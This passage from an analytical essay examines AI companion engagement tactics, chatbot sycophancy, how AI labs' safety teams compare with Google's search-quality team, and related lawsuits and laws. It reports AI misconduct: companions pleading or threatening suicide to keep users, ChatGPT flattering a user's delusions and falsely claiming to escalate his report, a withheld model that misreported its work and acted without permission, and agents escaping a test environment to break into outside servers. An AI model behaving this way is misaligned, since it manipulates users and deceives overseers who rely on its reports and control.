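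A third experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long attachment. Chen and Hiniker studied long attachments by interviewing 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared extracts from their chats. Some companions begged for love or started unwanted sexual scenes, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study can't show how common this behavior is.

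The results in the right-hand column of the table give companies a motive to correct some of this. A companion that grabs or pleads may keep a user slightly longer but lose them as a customer later. People were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, but the differences are large. The hint, however, kept people longest, and their intention to quit was no higher than after a neutral goodbye. A company that cared only about retention would therefore drop the clingy replies and keep the hint. In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas suggests that companies that earn money from engagement reconsider these tactics, or consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". This is sound business advice, but companies that followed it would still use the tactic that users are least likely to resent.

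*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that people are less likely to stay because they are curious if they sense an intention to manipulate them. This gives users some defence, but it would weaken if companies used the experiments to find hints that nobody notices.

### Does heavy use make people worse off?

Keeping someone on an app for 80 extra seconds does little harm by itself. The larger worry is that months of heavy use leave people lonelier. The best-known evidence on this comes from OpenAI's two studies with MIT.

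*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day study of 981 people who were told to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes on all four measures, even after the researchers allowed for people's earlier scores.

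The researchers did not randomise how long people chatted, so the result doesn't establish cause. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier, seen fewer people and talked to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT did them no harm. Adjusting for initial loneliness can't remove the effect of a later event. The data are also consistent with the chatbot taking up evenings that participants would have spent with friends.

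The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but the season could have caused both changes.

The random assignment does show that design affects use. People with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. At the same level of use, the voice groups were also a little less lonely and less dependent than the text group, although this advantage faded as daily use rose. A feature that increases use is therefore not always harmful, so a company can't identify harmful features by their popularity.

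Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies for the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Of those replies, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of users, and only a minority of survey respondents, whether power users or not, thought of ChatGPT as a friend. People chose whether to answer the survey, so those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented.

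An average can look good even when a small group of users does badly. This matters more for companion apps, where emotional conversation is the normal use. But both studies concern ChatGPT, and 71.5 per cent of participants in the month-long trial had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, which may be because of the kind of person who seeks out a companion chatbot, the habits they learned from using one, or both.

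### The case for companions

Some of the best evidence that companions help comes from De Freitas, the lead researcher on manipulative goodbyes. He and his colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to a companion relieves loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. One set of participants in that research talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This relief is a real benefit to someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, and a company that discouraged all long conversations would take it away.

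A week is short, though, and the benefit may depend on what the companion replaces. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which companions gave people emotional support, but also a randomised trial in which a companion drew some groups' time and energy away from other people.

Adults also say that the relationship matters to them, a claim that loneliness scores can't settle. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described something like grief, and the company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. OpenAI similarly restored GPT-4o for paying users. In both cases, the people who objected were among the most attached customers, and their complaint was reasonable because the company had altered a relationship it had sold them.

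A defender could add that television writers end episodes on cliffhangers and people don't think that's wrong. The comparison works for a companion that tells good stories, but less well for one that hints at more to come when a user has just said they are leaving, especially if it has nothing more to tell.

### What companies have given up

Companies have turned down some companion business, mostly when they lost little by doing so or when outsiders were pressing them. OpenAI lost only one customer among many when it split from Replika. Replika, as a companion app, could not give up companionship so easily.

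OpenAI repeatedly postponed the erotic chat for adults that Altman had announced, and by September 2026 it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had made the launch conditional on a reliable way to keep minors out. The delay counts in OpenAI's favour because it has presumably lost the company some subscribers, but OpenAI may still launch the product.

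Character.AI made a bigger sacrifice when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18. It announced the change in October 2025, while facing lawsuits and questions from regulators, and carried it out the following month. This correction deliberately reduced use, but it did so by removing a group of users from open-ended chat. It did not require Character.AI to change what its characters were rewarded for with everyone else.

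OpenAI went further in restricting the behaviour itself with the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August 2026. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan, a technology columnist, takes this as an admission that OpenAI knows its adult product is harmful and could fix it. Elgan has a fair point that OpenAI could fix it, since a company that can forbid a behaviour for one age group can forbid it for another. But the restriction doesn't show that OpenAI thinks the adult product is harmful. The company may think that adults can enjoy a pretence that would confuse a 13-year-old.

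### What would a correction look like?

Some corrections would be easy. Chai could have stopped its 2023 method from penalizing good endings with one change to the labels. When a user had said goodbye, a reply that let them go could have been counted as a success or left out of the data. The 30-day test gives some reason to think retention would survive this change, because the signal that lengthened conversations least improved retention more than the signal that lengthened them most. A company could check with an A/B test, and if retention held up, it would have no commercial reason to refuse the correction.

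Harm from heavy use is more difficult to correct, because usage figures can't show it and a company would first have to test for it. The company could ask for volunteers to use a companion that brings conversations to a natural close after an hour, give it to a random half of them, and compare the groups' loneliness and time with friends six months later. This would provide the causal evidence missing from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Companion companies already run experiments on live users every time they release a model, so the main obstacle is that they might not like the answer. For the result to affect what they release, they would need to commit beforehand to not launching a version that increases use and worsens those measures.

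Companies would also need a way to respect people who simply like long conversations. They could use the kind of survey Kleinberg and colleagues suggested to ask users, between chats, how much time they want to spend. If someone chooses an hour but regularly stays for three, the company can help them leave without overruling them. There may be nothing to correct when someone chooses three hours and is doing well.

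That leaves the person who chooses three hours, still wants them on reflection, and is slowly losing touch with their friends. A survey might detect this, but any fix would make the product seem worse to that customer, who could move their subscription to an app whose companion never ends the conversation. If every app had to follow the same rule, they couldn't avoid the fix by switching, but they could still object that how they spend their evenings is their own business.

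## Do lab safety teams resemble search-quality teams?

When a fix would make a product less popular, someone inside the company has to persuade others to make it. At Google, the search-quality team does much of that persuading. AI companies divide similar work among several teams, some more like the search-quality team than others. Staff who catch outside abusers have nearly the same job as people who fight search spam, whereas staff responsible for a chatbot's tone have a harder job, because faults in tone come from their own company's training and may increase usage.

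### How Google reviews a change to search

Google judges changes to search by raters' scores and live experiments. Raters score single results on several qualities or compare whole pages of results side by side (Google, 2008). Google can test only a sample of searches, since many millions of those it receives each day are new to it.

The process has grown since then. Google has reported using more than 10,000 raters around the world, who all work from the same published guidelines. In one year, it ran 383,605 quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side comparisons with its raters. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year*, John Mueller has put the yearly total at more than 700,000 tests and 4,700 launches, which is about 150 tests per launch.

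Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information* explains that data scientists, product managers and engineers then review the results and decide whether to launch the change. Privacy and legal staff carry out separate checks. The raters therefore provide evidence for the decision but do not make it. The document does not specify how often the reviewers reject a change or how much weight the product managers give to revenue.

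Launching many small changes makes mistakes easier to trace. If one of the day's 13 changes makes search results worse, Google can reverse it and keep the other 12. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. In April 2025, it had to withdraw a bundle of changes to remove the worst of the flattery.

### How the teams compare

OpenAI's own posts and a series of leaks have made its internal arrangements unusually well known. The table compares Google's search-quality team with three kinds of safety work at OpenAI.

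| | Search quality | Tone | User wellbeing | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is asked to improve | Unpaid results | How the chatbot treats people | Replies to people in distress | Protection against severe harm, such as major cyberattacks |
| How it measures success | Raters' scores and live experiments | Testers' judgement, evaluations and user feedback | Standards set with clinicians | Tests of dangerous abilities |
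| How much feedback it gets | Hundreds of thousands of tests a year | Millions of user choices, which can favour flattery | Less, from rare and private conversations | Very little about the worst harms |
| Who exploits the proxy | Site owners | The company's own model | The company's own model | Criminals, and possibly the model |
| Whether it can stop a launch | Reviewers must approve each change | Not in April 2025, but OpenAI has since promised to make behaviour launch-blocking | Unclear, though OpenAI tests replies about suicide before launch | Yes, if a model fails a launch-blocking test |
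| How far it is from revenue goals | Separate from advertising sales, though revenue targets reached it in 2019 | Close, since return visits helped to select the April 2025 model | Needs the product team's help to add features | Further away, but a delayed launch delays income |

The people who work on tone have plenty of data, but much of it comes from the users being flattered. A search rater judges results for someone else's question and gains nothing from a kind answer. OpenAI has people who could do similar work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. These prompts can include sensitive personal information, so OpenAI can't share them with 10,000 raters as freely as Google shares web pages.

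Even a reader with no stake in the product may find it hard to say what is wrong with a chatbot's manner. In a job advertisement for work on its models' personality, OpenAI describes problems where "the signal is noisy, the failures are qualitative", and asks for "strong taste for model behavior". Taste helps people spot faults early, but a judgement based on taste is hard to defend to colleagues who have a favourable A/B test result.

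Wellbeing staff can use a standard from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, ChatGPT gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised regular updates. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, complained more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them (quoted by Santa Clara University).

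In 2026, OpenAI reported a further improvement from giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context. Its measure of safe responses rose by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. The change apparently didn't make ChatGPT less popular, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if users liked safer replies less.

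Work on catastrophic risks is the part of lab safety that least resembles search-quality work. Google can learn from thousands of small errors because someone who gets a poor result usually loses a minute and searches again. An AI developer can't learn to prevent devastating cyberattacks by trial and error, because even one would do too much harm.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar criticism when he resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch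 reports quits* (2026), and thinks OpenAI moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's criticism concerns time, the fourth condition for correction. Trial and error is a reasonable way to fix a chatbot that uses too many emoji, but a poor way to protect a user who stops taking medication on the chatbot's advice, and a worse way to prevent an attack on a power grid.

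### Spammers work for themselves

The biggest difference between the two kinds of team is who exploits the proxy. When a site owner tricks Google into ranking a worthless review, the owner earns a commission and Google gets an annoyed user, so nearly everyone at Google has reason to want the site demoted. But when a model learns to flatter users, its developer's own results show higher approval and more return visits.

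In other respects, the AI company has the easier task. OpenAI can inspect a model, retrain it or restore an earlier version, while Google has no such control over spammers. Spammers also study each ranking change and look for a way around it, whereas a model already in use doesn't normally adapt to its developer's fixes. But if the developer trains the next model on the same sort of feedback, that model may learn to flatter again. AI companies therefore have more control over the source of flattery than search companies have over the source of spam, but they have less incentive to use that control.

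OpenAI also has staff whose work closely resembles fighting spam. Its Intelligence and Investigations team looks for coordinated misuse, such as covert influence operations linked to China, as two members explained at an OpenAI event. A separate small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others and can ban their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. In both cases, outsiders are abusing the product, and the company benefits from stopping them.

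Banning accounts doesn't stop a model from flattering users. When ChatGPT encourages a user's delusions, that user is the victim, and banning them would leave the fault in place for the next user.

### The tools that nobody had switched on

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced user Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted nearly a month and ran to more than a million words. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed the transcript in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

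Adler ran some of the conversations through classifiers, programs that label messages automatically. OpenAI and MIT had developed the classifiers for research on emotional wellbeing and published them that March. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reported that more than 90 per cent affirmed that Brooks was unique. OpenAI had called the research a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in practice.

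So OpenAI had classifiers that could have detected this fault before Brooks's ordeal began, and there is no public sign that the company was using them. But Adler ran them on a conversation already known to have gone badly wrong, so his test can't show how often they would wrongly flag a healthy one.

False alarms matter a great deal at ChatGPT's size. OpenAI estimates that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in 2025. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 504,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If each reviewer could handle 500 cases a week, OpenAI would need 17,000 reviewers, more than Google's reported number of raters.

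A test before launch avoids most of this problem. Engineers comparing two versions of a model only have to see whether the classifiers flag one version's chats more often than the other's, without working out which users are in trouble, and false alarms should be about equally common in both. Although the cost of reviewing individual chats is a good reason not to have a person check every alarm, it does little to justify leaving the classifiers out of launch tests.

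Brooks eventually recognised the fault himself and tried to report it. ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, but the company confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and later sent a general message about errors, encouraging him to click thumbs-down on bad replies. Adler sympathised with the staff, who face an enormous number of questions. But a thumbs-down would have recorded only that one user disliked one reply, without any information about the month that led up to it.

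OpenAI employs a tiny group to search through millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing conversations, and the group can't keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users express suicidal intent in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million people.

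Google's raters judge a planned change before most users see it, while Sarah's former team reads conversations after the model has replied. Hiring more readers would shorten the delay, but the team could help future users most by passing its findings to the people who train the model. It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI has a regular way of doing that.

### Who can hold back a product?

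Even when safety staff detect a problem, they may not know how much influence they have. OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea of suggesting breaks during very long ChatGPT sessions from the company's research with MIT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The findings came out in March 2025, and ChatGPT began suggesting breaks in August, after reports of severe effects on some users.

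The sceptics had a valid criticism of the study, but a pop-up is easy to try. A company that tests hundreds of thousands of ideas, as Google does, could have tried it in March and measured the effect.

That August, OpenAI also reorganised its Model Behavior team. In April, the company had overruled the team's doubts about the flattering update. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025) reports that the team's about 14 researchers joined Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training, and now answer to its head, Max Schwarzer. Model Behavior's founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project at OpenAI.

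The change could strengthen the team, because researchers who work alongside the people choosing the reward signals may be able to prevent flattery instead of objecting to it just before a launch. It could also weaken the team, because its researchers now report to the person responsible for the models they judge. Google created a stronger version of this conflict when it put one executive in charge of both search and advertising. Post Training doesn't sell anything, but its leaders still want to release their models.

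The best example of safety staff prevailing came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

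In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its launch, and 16 months later it blocked a launch over behaviour even though the model was more capable than its predecessor. The staff who run those tests now have more authority.

The case is less informative about flattery. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after revealing in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. And it expected its future models to be even more capable, so it lost less by holding this one back. There seems to be no public case of an AI company holding back a model for being too flattering after users had preferred it in an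 A/B test.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its catastrophic-risk team, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dividing the work could bring risk testing closer to the engineers who build the models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to object to risky models.

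### The dismissals of October 2026

Three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

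The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made it public on 8 October. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

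OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer.

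Search companies need secrecy too, because site owners would evade Google's spam detection if they knew exactly how it worked. But an evaluator such as METR needs details to find faults that the company has missed, although a leak could still help rivals or attackers. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. Whatever the three who were dismissed did, colleagues who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less. OpenAI could limit this effect by explaining which rule the three broke and how staff can share such information properly.

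### What outsiders can check

Bevendorff and colleagues could measure the spam in Google's results without asking Google's permission. Researchers can test chatbots for flattery in much the same way, but they can't see how an AI company monitors its own models unless the company shows them.

METR had some of that access when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would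 detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By METR's reasoning, Anthropic's detection will also have to improve as its models become more capable, because the models' limitations will offer less protection.

Internal vetoes are even harder to study. If a tester persuades a manager to drop a model that flatters users in its first week, nothing launches and the press probably never hears about it. Employees are more likely to tell journalists about objections that were overruled, as they did with the April 2025 update, and companies are more likely to announce vetoes that make them look careful. Some researchers may not object because they expect to lose, so a company with no overruled objections could have discouraged safety staff rather than powerful ones.

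A company could settle much of this by publishing a yearly list of the objections its staff raised before launches, with the type of fault, the A/B test result and the final decision for each. The A/B results would reveal the most, because they would show how often safety staff win when they oppose a version that users prefer.

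## What have courts, regulators and public criticism made companies correct?

A company may make its chatbot safer, even if that loses users, to avoid a damages award, a fine or a scandal. Since August 2025, families, state governments and legislators have put this kind of pressure on AI companies, mostly over children and people in crisis. OpenAI and Character.AI have since introduced parental controls, age checks and limits for minors. Outsiders have had less visible effect on what companies reward their models for. California's legislature removed a clause against encouraging engagement from a chatbot bill before passing the bill.

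### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, the first such case against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, the family alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it through its memory, humanlike manner and sycophancy. They say Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025.

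The family also alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking:

| Rules of | What the quoted text required | How the family interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | A firm refusal protected people in crisis |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put engagement first |
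| February 2025 | Take extra care, try to prevent imminent harm, and never encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI no longer prohibited the subject |

The quotations show that OpenAI changed its rules, but not why. A company might tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation because a flat refusal could leave a desperate person alone. The 2022 rule also seems narrower than the family suggests, since someone can mention suicidal thoughts without asking for content that promotes suicide. The replies quoted in the complaint, in which ChatGPT helped Adam with his plans, would have broken the later rules too, so stricter wording might not have helped if the model didn't follow it.

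OpenAI's tests may have hidden that problem. The family infers from the company's technical report on GPT-5 that OpenAI had used single prompts to test how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions, and that the model had scored 100 per cent. In conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. A single prompt was a poor proxy for a conversation that lasted months. But OpenAI published the multi-turn test on 7 August, 19 days before the family sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused that correction.

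Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages with self-harm content in Adam's chats. If so, the company had detected the danger many times, but nothing it had in place ended the conversations or brought in someone who could help.

When the family amended the complaint, OpenAI declined to discuss the details but said that it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its court answer that November, the company denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

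The family's original complaint accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, and the amended one alleges intentional misconduct. TIME (2025) reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They will probably need internal messages and test results to do that. A lawsuit made Google's emails public, and a trial could similarly reveal how OpenAI weighed engagement when it chose GPT-4o.

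### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

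The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. This allegation bears on the reward signal, but the states' main charge is that the company made false safety claims. A company can respond to that charge by making the product safer or by claiming less. The Raines' argument that the design itself was defective puts more pressure on OpenAI to change the product, because more modest advertising would not answer it.

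OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It has been more combative in a private suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

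No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases. California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. That ruling made such cases easier to bring, but it did not decide whether the claims were true.

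Even a large damages award might not outweigh the income from a fault that users like. Suppose a more flattering model brings in an extra $100 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of leading to $200 million in damages. The expected damages are $40 million, so a company that considered only money would keep the model. A lawsuit also requires someone who can show serious harm and trace it to the product. Someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice is unlikely to blame the chatbot, let alone sue.

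### What the companion laws require

Legislators can act on harms that nobody would sue over. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and most of California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, both laws cover chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, and California's exempts customer-service and similar bots. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT could fall within the California definition if it can sustain such a relationship, even though most people use it for other things.

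| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it isn't human | When a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, up to once a day, and at least every three hours |
| Self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content, with crisis referrals | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts, with crisis referrals |
| Minors | Limits on sexually explicit content | No separate rule |
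| Annual reports to the state | From July 2027 | Not required |
| Limit on rewarding engagement | No | No |

These rules may save lives, but a company could obey all of them while training its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. The three-hour notice would rarely interrupt anyone. In OpenAI and MIT's month-long study, every participant averaged less than half an hour a day with ChatGPT. The notice would reach some of the heaviest users, who may need it most, but it says only that they are talking to a machine, which most of them already know.

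An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California Senate analysis. The bill also required regular outside audits. A California Assembly analysis records that psychiatrists who treat children supported the bill and technology trade groups opposed it. Legislators removed the engagement clause before the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October. The trade groups had opposed the whole bill, so their opposition doesn't show why legislators removed this clause.

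The clause might have been too broad, covering good storytelling as well as manipulative responses to users' goodbyes. It also addressed only what the chatbot does, so the company could still choose among models by how many users each one retained. A narrower rule could have prohibited attempts to delay a user who has said they are leaving. Regulators could check compliance with an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues.

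A further New York bill to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors reached its third reading in the state legislature.

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner. The FTC also asked how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change anything. The answers could help the FTC decide whether to bring cases later.

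### Did the pressure cause the changes?

Several product changes followed soon after lawsuits and new laws:

| Date | Outside pressure | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Months of criticism of GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI released GPT-5, a less sycophantic model |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine suit | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, and promised to strengthen them |
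| September 2025 | The FTC's inquiry | OpenAI introduced parental controls |
| October and November 2025 | California passed its law and New York's took effect | OpenAI reported better replies to people in distress, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors |
| January 2026 | California's law took effect | OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and give suspected minors a restricted version |
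| August 2026 | Florida's suit, filed in June | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens |

The Raines had asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and a form of age check four months after that. The timing and the overlap with the Raines' requests suggest that the lawsuit influenced OpenAI, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI may have started work on some of these features before anyone sued.

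The age check also had a commercial use, because OpenAI needed a reliable one before it could launch its planned erotic chat for adults.

The lawsuits did less to reduce flattery. OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which flattered less, when the Raines sued, so the criticism of April 2025 is a more likely cause of that correction. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raines' case, stayed available to paying users for almost six months after they sued.

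### How well the teen version works

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised more parental alerts and less "friend"-like behaviour. Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, drew on more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

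Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals testers thought it should have made. Testers also registered some accounts with adult ages and then told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never moved those accounts to the teen version over many days of testing.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that testers found ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep a conversation going. It still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in a crisis. A company that counted only follow-up questions would have recorded a success, and any rule that names one tactic carries this risk. Some invitations to keep talking may be appropriate in a crisis, so counting them wouldn't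 show how harmful they were.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Testers received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after explicit messages about suicide, but did receive them on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of such messages, but a delay in activating the controls would produce the same pattern. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by linking a new account, discussing only homework for a month and then sending an explicit message.

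OpenAI's objection is a weaker explanation for the missed referrals, because the institute says it first confirmed that the teen version was running. Common Sense Media's harsh verdict is somewhat more credible because the group receives funding from OpenAI. Without the test, parents would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's description.

### Could companies agree to hold back?

A company that gives up an engaging feature may lose customers to a rival that keeps it. Companies could avoid this by all giving it up together, but competitors who agree to limit their products may break antitrust law.

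Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of their models, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they rely on public statements and don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

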